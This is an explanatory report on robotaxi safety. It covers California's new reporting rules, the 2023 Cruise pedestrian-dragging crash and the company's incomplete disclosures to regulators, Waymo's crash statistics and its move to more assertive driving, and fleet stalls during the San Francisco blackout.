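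By December the California DMV had changed its mind and agreed to remove the reporting requirement altogether. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports. Companies argued that they now had more direct indicators of safety, such as crash rates compared with those of human drivers.

The California DMV explained the change in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The old rule covered any deactivation of automated driving, including precautionary and routine ones. The department said that when a safety driver was on board, many deactivations were discretionary or operational and did not indicate a failure. Reporting them all burdened companies and made it harder for the department to identify the events that mattered. It wanted data on actual performance problems rather than on "conservative safety practices."

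This is a good argument against counting cautious takeovers as failures, and independent critics such as Templeton had pointed out the measure's faults for years. But crash rates, the industry's preferred alternative, measure the software and the driver together when a safety driver is on board. A good driver prevents many of the crashes the software would have caused. Takeovers were the main public evidence of what the software would have done without the driver's intervention.

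The public also lost its only standard comparison of companies. Three months after the department adopted the new rules, Axios reported that there was still no common measure for companies' safety claims because the data were inconsistent.

### What the new measures reward

The rules that replaced the disengagement count on April 28, 2026 focus on system failures, immobilizations and hard braking, according to the California DMV. Companies that test must report these events and their mileage monthly, so outsiders could still calculate rates and rank companies if the department publishes the data. Companies had to start reporting 120 days after the rules took effect, so the new data cover a few months at most.

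**System failures.** The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a report whenever a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Degraded performance counts too, and a company cannot leave out a failure because a simulation predicted no crash. Counting only these takeovers rewards reliable hardware and software and removes the penalty for caution, since a test driver can take over early as a precaution without adding to the count.

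But a car can drive badly without malfunctioning. Uber's software in Tempe was working largely as its engineers had designed it when it failed to predict that Elaine Herzberg would cross the road. If an attentive operator had braked in time, Uber might have called the takeover a precaution. The rule lists software issues and the actions of other road users among the possible causes, which suggests a broad reading. The company still makes the first decision about what to report, though, and that discretion made disengagement counts hard to compare.

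An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, and someone must retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The department added this category because it had received reports of cars stopped in the road as driverless testing grew in 2021 and 2022.

Counting these stops penalizes caution less than it might seem to, because the count excludes cars that slow down, request advice from a remote assistant and then continue, as well as cars that pull over to the curb. Companies can improve their figures by training cars to find a better place to stop or to resume driving without a human driver. The boundary between counted and uncounted stops is a little unclear, because the reporting form lists a remote assistant's command as one way to remove a stuck car from the lane.

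Counting immobilizations works less well when a car should stay in its lane, as it sometimes should after a crash. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 was pulling over at the time. If it had stayed put until someone came to move it, the stop would probably have counted as an immobilization, while pulling over would not. A company that cared only about keeping its count low would therefore have a reason to make its cars move when they should wait.

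The reports give the length of each stop and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle, standing on rail tracks or stuck near others from the same fleet. The department can use these details to tell a harmless stop from a dangerous one, but a ranking by total immobilizations would leave them out.

**Hard braking.** The department first proposed to count braking harder than half the acceleration of gravity, on any public road, if the car lost 7 miles per hour within a second. It cited research linking hard braking by human drivers to slow reactions and a higher risk of crashing. Companies replied that hard braking is sometimes the right response. The final rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, and only when a car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour) while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half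 a second.

A company can reduce this count by improving its cars' predictions, so that the cars slow down earlier and more gently. It can also program the cars to brake hard in fewer situations. Uber's one-second delay would have lowered a count like this one while making the car more dangerous.

To help tell the two apart, each report must include the kind of object the software detected, its distance and how fast the gap was closing. Frequent hard braking for "no recognized object" suggests false alarms, which better judgment would reduce, while hard braking for a pedestrian who stepped into the road suggests the car responded correctly.

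None of these reports cover ordinary hesitation. A car that lets ten safe gaps pass before turning at an intersection has not malfunctioned, needed rescuing or braked hard, even if a line of drivers is waiting behind it.

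## Cruise's expansion and the crash of October 2023

Cruise reported far fewer disengagements per mile than Waymo for 2022, but its cars were stalling in San Francisco traffic that year. The company had started driverless rides there in September 2021 and began charging for them in June 2022. That month, a bug made about a dozen of its cars stop in one intersection and block traffic for hours.

Some people at Cruise wanted to run fewer cars in parts of the city to reduce the risk of more incidents. Executives at General Motors, which owned about 79 percent of Cruise, asked whether Cruise's processes were robust enough. Kyle Vogt, by then Cruise's chief executive, dismissed the concerns, according to people familiar with the discussions who were interviewed for *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). Vogt wanted to win customers across the country before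 Waymo did. By September 2022, Cruise had permits for Phoenix, was working on Austin, and had looked at Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

In the summer of 2023 Cruise argued with San Francisco's city attorney and fire department over further incidents. Vogt told employees that the company had to stand up to regulators the way Elon Musk does. According to Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, Cruise's cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency crews and clogged streets, and the hearings on its expansion were contentious (*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, 2024).

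The state's utilities commission, the CPUC, nevertheless approved an expansion of Cruise's paid service in August 2023. Within days, a long line of stopped Cruise cars blocked streets in the North Beach neighborhood. A week after the approval, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, injuring the car's passenger. The California DMV then asked Cruise to cut its fleet by half.

Cruise was now under pressure over both kinds of error. Its cars had stalled when they should have kept moving, and the fire truck collision raised the question of whether they also failed to wait when necessary. Halving the fleet reduced the chances for either error, but it did not make any car more cautious or improve its judgment.

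### The crash, second by second

The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the October crash for Cruise and GM. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the CPUC, with much of Exponent's technical detail blacked out. Koopman later combined the timelines from the two reports.

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street in downtown San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic blocking her way.

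| Seconds from contact with the Cruise car | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Cruise's software orders the car to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
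| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel problem and starts to stop the car | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet farther on | 0 |

Cruise's software tracked the Nissan and the woman accurately until the Nissan hit her. The paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. It did not account for what might happen if they collided.

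The impact carried the woman over the Nissan's hood and onto its roof. Within a second, the Cruise car's software began to lose track of her, and it last recognized her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. The car braked only because the software detected something in the road ahead, and it had slowed by half a mile per hour when it hit her.

### Whether the car could have avoided her

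Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the woman, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Drivers typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking to a stop from this speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver would therefore typically need at least 3.1 seconds to stop, and the Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

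A computer can react faster than that. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if its software had triggered braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in the car's lane at that same moment, so software that reacted only once she landed would have had no time to recognize the danger, while software that reacted to the Nissan hitting her would have had about two seconds. Exponent wrote that a collision might have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

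To respond earlier, the software only had to treat a person being hit in the next lane as a reason to slow down, without predicting that she would be thrown into its own lane. Such events are so rare that slowing for every one of them would barely delay a fleet. Koopman similarly concluded that a robotaxi should not ignore a nearby collision between a vehicle and a pedestrian, because the consequences are unpredictable.

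Koopman also criticized how the Cruise car behaved before the Nissan hit her. The Cruise car sped up by 8 miles per hour during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She was, but the extra speed left the car less time to deal with a surprise. Koopman thought this might have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep the pedestrian safe.

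Cruise's managers were less willing to see a fault. After the DMV asked why the car had not anticipated the danger, the company's deputy general counsel and head of global government affairs agreed in private messages that regulators were posing "insane" hypotheticals. Dan Luu, a software engineer, transcribed the exchange in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, which side of the car was involved and how severe the impact seemed. In some cases the car was supposed to stay stopped, and in many others it was supposed to pull out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), these responses were meant to minimize "safety risks and other disruption." Pulling over makes sense after a scraped fender, because a car stopped in a traffic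 lane can get hit from behind or hold up an ambulance.

On October 2 the software miscalculated where the impact had occurred. It relied on its tracking of the woman just before contact, when she was lying face down in front of the car, too low and too close for the lidar to detect her properly. Only her raised leg was visible, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over. It would have made an emergency stop if it had classified the impact as frontal.

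A map error made matters worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where this maneuver was supposed to end. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop.

After a collision, the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible person, so its failure to recognize the woman as a pedestrian did not affect this decision. Cruise had therefore designed a car that could hit something it treated as a possible person and drive on by itself, as long as the impact seemed to be on the car's side. In this case, the car waited a twentieth of a second before driving on.

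Even a short wait before moving again would have helped. In Koopman's timeline, remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the collision, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. One of them later recalled that they could "see and hear the bumps." Koopman argued that the car should have stayed still until the staff had assessed the situation. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

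The rule from the earlier left-turn example shows how cautious the car should have been. Suppose, using invented numbers, that blocking the lane until remote staff have checked the cameras costs $5 and dragging someone costs $5 million. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in a million. Right after the car has hit something that may be a person, no software could justify an estimate that low without a check.

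The car's left camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. One wheel then slipped against her, and the software treated the resulting difference in wheel speeds as a fault and stopped the car. Without that fault response, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop.

According to Cruise's recall filing, its update to the collision software would have kept the car stationary on October 2, so the car would not have dragged the woman. The company did not explain whether the new version was better at locating people, which would be an improvement in judgment, or simply stayed stopped after more kinds of collisions, which would be more caution.

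### Whether complaints about blocked lanes shaped the pullover

Koopman raised the possibility that complaints about stalled cars led to the pullover, but only as something "one can imagine." If the city and the press kept criticizing Cruise for blocking traffic, its engineers had a reason to get cars out of the way quickly, even after a collision.

The best evidence for it is Cruise's reference to "other disruption." The design was evidently meant in part to avoid blocking lanes, but complaints weren't necessarily the reason, since any robotaxi company would want to avoid blocking traffic for the sake of its passengers and the city.

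The dates count somewhat against the idea that public pressure led Cruise to make its cars pull over after collisions. The recalled collision software goes back to October 2021, about eight months before Cruise's first paid rides and the stall that blocked an intersection for hours. Cruise may have changed the pullover rules after that, and complaints may have influenced the changes or discouraged engineers from making cars stay put more often. Exponent reviewed Cruise's internal documents on the purpose of the pullover and the reasons for its rules, but that passage is redacted in the public version of its report. The known facts support only the conclusion that Cruise wanted its cars out of traffic after many collisions, partly to limit disruption, but nobody has shown that public pressure was the reason.

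### What Cruise told regulators

Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise reported the crash. Its lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but did not interview the regulators.

Cruise's first statements left out the dragging because the people writing them did not know about it. At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, Matt Wood, the company's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had moved again after stopping. More than 100 employees knew by the time Cruise began meeting with officials later that morning. While preparing for the meeting with NHTSA, the deputy general counsel called the movement the "biggest issue candidly."

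Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then wait for questions. Wood tried to play it in four meetings that day. In the three with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, his home internet connection reportedly made the video freeze or go blank, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. In the fourth, the video ran properly, and officials from the city's transportation agency, police and fire department noticed the movement and asked about it.

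The DMV disputes part of this account. Its officials remembered a video that ended when the car first stopped, and one of the Cruise employees at the meeting agreed with them. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, but that it didn't matter because the company should have explained in words what happened.

Some employees knew that regulators had missed the dragging. After the DMV meeting, the deputy general counsel wrote that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian," according to Luu's notes. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon but did not upload it for the DMV until October 13. Its first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, although the agency requires a description of what happens after a crash. The third, filed in early November, included it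 after GM urged Cruise to be more thorough.

Cruise was less open with the press. On October 3 its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped right after hitting the woman, even after senior members of the team knew it had moved again. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith called the company's failure to tell reporters the whole truth the "undeniably egregious part" of the affair.

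Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may accept such a charge partly to avoid a trial, and the charge concerned a written report, while much of Quinn Emanuel's review dealt with meetings. Even so, the admission is a good reason to doubt the finding about intent, which came from a law firm working for Cruise and GM.

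### What the penalties were for

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Other penalties followed over the next 13 months:

| Date | Agency | Consequence | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits | Unsafe response to a pedestrian, and failure to disclose the pullover |
| November 2, 2023 | NHTSA (recall filed by Cruise) | Recall of 950 driving systems | Cars could pull over after a collision when they should stay put |
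| 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 settlement | Alleged withholding of information and misleading public comments |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million fine | Crash reports that omitted the dragging |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | False report to NHTSA |

The CPUC amount, reported in Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, is higher than the $75,000 Cruise offered in January 2024. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) reports the NHTSA fine. Claims Journal reported the length of the Justice Department agreement, under which prosecutors put off the criminal case while the company meets certain conditions.

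The three payments totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny sum for a company that investors had valued at around $30 billion in early 2021. All three were for what Cruise reported or failed to report, not for hitting or dragging the woman. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. The DMV gave two reasons for its decision, one about driving and one about disclosure.

It is hard to tell whether the crash or Cruise's poor disclosure mattered more to the DMV. Koopman thought that the disclosure was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. That view fits what happened at a meeting on October 16, eight days before the suspension, when one state official accused Cruise of misleading the DMV and another told the company that it had a duty to volunteer such facts. But Cruise's chief legal officer told a colleague that the department's main concern was the car's failure to tell a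 person from another object underneath it. The DMV might have suspended the permits over the driving alone, though perhaps for a shorter time.

Cruise's earlier record played a smaller formal role. On October 16 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether its cars were "exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians," and included three other incidents besides the crash. The DMV did not mention stalled cars or blocked fire crews in the two grounds it gave for its suspension. Those incidents had probably made officials much less willing to trust Cruise's account, but that is an inference from the sequence of events.

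The suspension did more than the crash to make Cruise stop its cars. On October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the problem. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case." Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide on October 26, two days after losing its permits, and listed the DMV's decision among its reasons.

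Vogt was right that such crashes were rare. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. But Cruise was planning to grow, and the same defect could injure people regularly in a larger fleet. At the estimated rate, 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would have between one such collision every two years and five a year.

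### Why GM stopped funding robotaxis

In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to build up the business and an increasingly competitive market. Many people instead believe that the October 2023 crash, or the way Cruise handled it, destroyed the company.

The second account has considerable support. Because of the crash and its aftermath, Cruise lost its California permits and stopped its driverless service everywhere else. Vogt resigned within weeks. Nine more people left in December 2023, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams, according to a Cruise blog post. The company also cut about a quarter of its workforce. GM reduced its spending on Cruise to contain losses and put its own people in charge.

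But according to Welch, GM still thought in January 2024 that Cruise had good technology, and it planned to relaunch the business under tighter control. It did not end its funding until 14 months after the crash. Cruise had also been missing its targets for years. It had once hoped to run a robotaxi service by the end of 2019. GM had bought out SoftBank's Vision Fund, one of Cruise's largest outside investors, well before the crash.

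The two accounts also overlap, because the crash added to the costs and competition that GM complained about. Every month without driverless service gave competitors more time to gain customers and experience, and made it more expensive for Cruise to catch up. But Cruise needed billions of dollars from GM and might have closed even without the crash, so it is a weaker example of the market punishing unsafe driving than it first appears.

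## Waymo's safety record and its turn to assertive driving, 2020 to 2025

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and started on a small scale in Austin in 2024. It drove few miles in each city at first. In San Francisco, its cars drove 70,000 miles without a human driver in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The driverless cars stayed off freeways through 2024.

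### How Waymo limits its driver

Waymo described its methods in two blog posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Outsiders can't check most of the company's account.

The driving software comes from a large AI model that Waymo calls its Foundation Model. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the second part can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane is physically clear. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses it to train smaller versions.

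A separate layer of onboard software checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. The driving model can't override this minimum level of caution. Such a layer is probably better at preventing a bad move than a needless wait, since a stopped car rarely breaks a physical limit.

Waymo trains and tests its software in closed-loop simulation, where the simulated traffic reacts to the car. An open-loop test replays recorded traffic, which can't make room for a car that inches forward. Closed-loop tests can include the give-and-take that the planners behind Trautman's freezing robots lacked. During training, the software receives rewards and penalties for its actions. Waymo doesn't publish their sizes, which presumably affect how readily its cars proceed.

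Another AI system, the Critic, reviews driving on the road and in simulation. It flags unsafe moves, traffic violations, uncomfortable braking and jerky turns. Waymo then generates better responses to the flagged situations, trains the driving software on them and tests the result in simulation. It releases the new version only if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo also prepares a safety case before releasing a new configuration, as California now requires.

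Waymo says that without the Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework." But the company built the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same Foundation Model, so all three may have the same blind spots. Waymo also has a commercial reason to promote these safeguards. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* pointed out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favor a company with its head start.

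### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 expected from human drivers. There were also 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone, about 180 instead of an expected 1,020, and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed.

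Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and it counts them regardless of who was at fault. It builds the human benchmark in four steps:

1. It collects police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. It divides the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Only the second rate is comparable to a robotaxi's.
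3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes.
4. For injury crashes, it adds an estimate of those that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA puts at about 32 percent of the total.

Without the last step, the rate for human drivers would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower.

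Waymo's researchers have published this kind of comparison in peer-reviewed journals. They found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types. Waymo summarized the paper's results as 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92 percent fewer with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists.

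Waymo's cars also had fewer insurance claims than human-driven cars. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. The age of the human-driven cars seems to explain little of this gap, since the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent compared with the newest ones, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports.

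The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Teoh and colleagues read the reports that robotaxi companies filed with NHTSA from mid-2021 through 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. The answer was yes or possibly for only 22 percent of the 736 crashes they kept for analysis. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than human drivers'. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

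The two comparisons differ a lot by city:

| City | Injury crashes, company's comparison, through June 2026 | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS comparison, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 3% more |
| Atlanta | 87% fewer | Not covered |
| All | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

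The Austin figure from IIHS rests on two crashes, so it means little. The gap in San Francisco arises partly because the columns count different kinds of crashes and partly because the human benchmarks differ. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas and did not add unreported crashes, while Waymo gave extra weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's benchmark is closer to like-for-like. Even against the lower IIHS figure, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be about half the human one.

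Waymo's advantage over human drivers was not obvious at first. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes of all kinds in San Francisco and reported 14.1 per million miles for Waymo's driverless pilot, 15.5 for human Uber drivers, and about 60 for Cruise's driverless cars. Chance could easily explain the difference between Waymo and the Uber drivers, because Waymo had driven only about a million miles.

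Waymo has improved least on rear-end crashes, the kind that troubled Google's early test cars. Rear-end crashes that injured someone were down 48 percent, compared with 96 percent for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40 percent less often, though with only 13 such crashes, the true rate could be about the same as for human drivers. Hesitant driving by the robotaxis may explain some of these crashes, as may distracted drivers behind them.

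### Objections to the numbers

Most of the data come from Waymo. Falsifying the crash counts would be risky, since NHTSA can investigate and Cruise paid a fine for incomplete reports. The mileage is easier to doubt, because no national rule requires companies to report it and Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo's figures too. But even if Waymo had driven only half the miles it claims, its injury rate would still be 64 percent below its human benchmark. Other robotaxi companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

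Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also object that Waymo drives only on mapped city roads. Waymo addresses much of this by leaving freeways out of the human data and matching locations. It can't adjust for time of day, because its data on human driving are annual averages. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41 percent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers.

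The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That makes it the right comparison for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent today, but a low standard for a machine that can't get drunk. Teoh and colleagues wrote that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe." Waymo uses a stricter standard in some of its testing, a simulated driver who is sober and watching the hazard. It hasn't turned that standard into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

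Robotaxis also often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving better. In the IIHS data, nearly half of the Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. Empty trips can't explain the whole reduction, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by the same 82 percent.

The evidence on deaths is the weakest part of the record. The IIHS data included no deaths for Waymo, while human drivers in the same places were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none, and about six over 271 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total distance is close to the 275 million miles from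 the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

All these figures measure only crashes. They exclude incidents in which a car blocks an ambulance or makes an illegal turn without hitting anything, as well as the school bus violations and freeway incidents that later led regulators to act. Waymo counts crashes in which another driver hits one of its stopped cars. To match police data, however, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits someone else.

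### "Confidently assertive"

For years San Francisco drivers knew Waymo's cars as overly polite. When one reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it waited. By mid-2025 people had begun to notice a change. SFist (2025) reported that the cars now started rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had almost finished crossing. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting the cars' behavior, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness." Waymo confirmed that the change was deliberate.

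In a Wall Street Journal article, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) collected more examples. One driver watched two Waymos change lanes at the same time in a tunnel. At a four-way stop with several lanes, another Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signaling. Another startled a man in a crosswalk by accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. In September, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a sign prohibiting U-turns. They pulled the car over, and a Waymo employee apologized through its speaker. California police could not yet ticket a driverless car.

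Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive." He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco." So Waymo made its cars less hesitant at least partly to grow. One regular passenger's experience illustrates the commercial benefit. She used to avoid taking Waymos downtown, after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they get around as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars uncomfortably closely.

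### A looser threshold or better judgment

The examples don't all point to the same explanation. Ludwick mentioned a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. The law forbids crossing a double yellow line, but a driver also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and most people would go around the truck. Waymo's cars now do the same. To do it well, the software has to distinguish a parked truck from one waiting at a red light and detect whether the oncoming lane is clear. That takes better judgment, but Waymo must also have decided to allow some rule-breaking that it previously prohibited.

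The earlier starts at crosswalks look more like a looser risk threshold. A pedestrian who has passed the front of the car is probably out of danger, but could still turn back for a dropped phone. The new software accepts some of that small risk to save a second or two, instead of waiting for it to disappear as the old software did. If the new software also predicts better whether a person will turn back, its judgment has improved too.

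The U-turn was a mistake, and it may have had nothing to do with the new style. The software may have failed to detect the sign. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, and it would not discuss specific incidents with Bindley. Changing lanes without signaling is also hard to explain as a useful trade-off, since signaling takes almost no time.

Crash rates provide a partial test of whether Waymo's judgment improved, because crashes should have become more frequent if it had only loosened its threshold. The 56.7-million-mile paper covers driving up to about early 2025, before most reports of the new style. Since then Waymo has driven almost four times as far. In the totals through June 2026, its reduction in injury crashes is still 96 percent at intersections and has risen from 92 to 93 percent for pedestrians.

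More recent totals are also steady. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes through December 2025, through March 2026 (*From the road*, 2026), and through June 2026. About 100 million of the 271 million miles date from 2026. If the injury-crash rate had doubled in those miles, the overall reduction would have dropped to about 75 percent.

These comparisons are rough. Waymo has added cities and adjusted its methods, and it pools data from all its software versions, so a small increase in one city could go unnoticed. Crash rates also omit close calls such as the one in the crosswalk. Still, if a fleet proceeds more readily without injuring more people per mile, its judgment has probably improved, in addition to any change Waymo made to the threshold. The improvement may have come first and made the more assertive style safe enough to adopt.

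Data on hesitation would help to settle this. Waymo presumably knows how many safe gaps its cars pass up and how long they hold up other traffic, since its Critic reviews how smoothly they drive. It hasn't published those numbers, so the public evidence that its cars hesitate less consists of anecdotes and the company's own statements.

### The San Francisco blackout

Less than three weeks after Bindley's article, Waymo's cars were in the news for being too cautious. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But in some cases a car sends a request to remote assistance staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer.

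Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the CPUC:

| Time on December 20 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars have few problems with them for several hours |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed their usual level, and answers slow down |
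| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park its cars or bring them back |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car needed outside help to continue. Some of the cars were stuck in ordinary congestion rather than at dark traffic lights. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Workers had to retrieve the others, and in two cases police or firefighters moved a car. Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential and declined to give it at a CPUC conference on January 9, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. It released the figure three weeks later.

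The cars handled most of the dark traffic lights. They crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But hundreds of cars needed the same small group of remote operators at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) put the number of operators at 70, for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

An example with invented numbers shows why the breakdown came so suddenly. Suppose 70 assistants can each answer one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends 50 requests a minute. Hardly any car has to wait. If a blackout raises the total to 80, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, each possibly stopped at an intersection, and the last in line will wait more than four more minutes. Stanford CIS also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them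 in a particular order.

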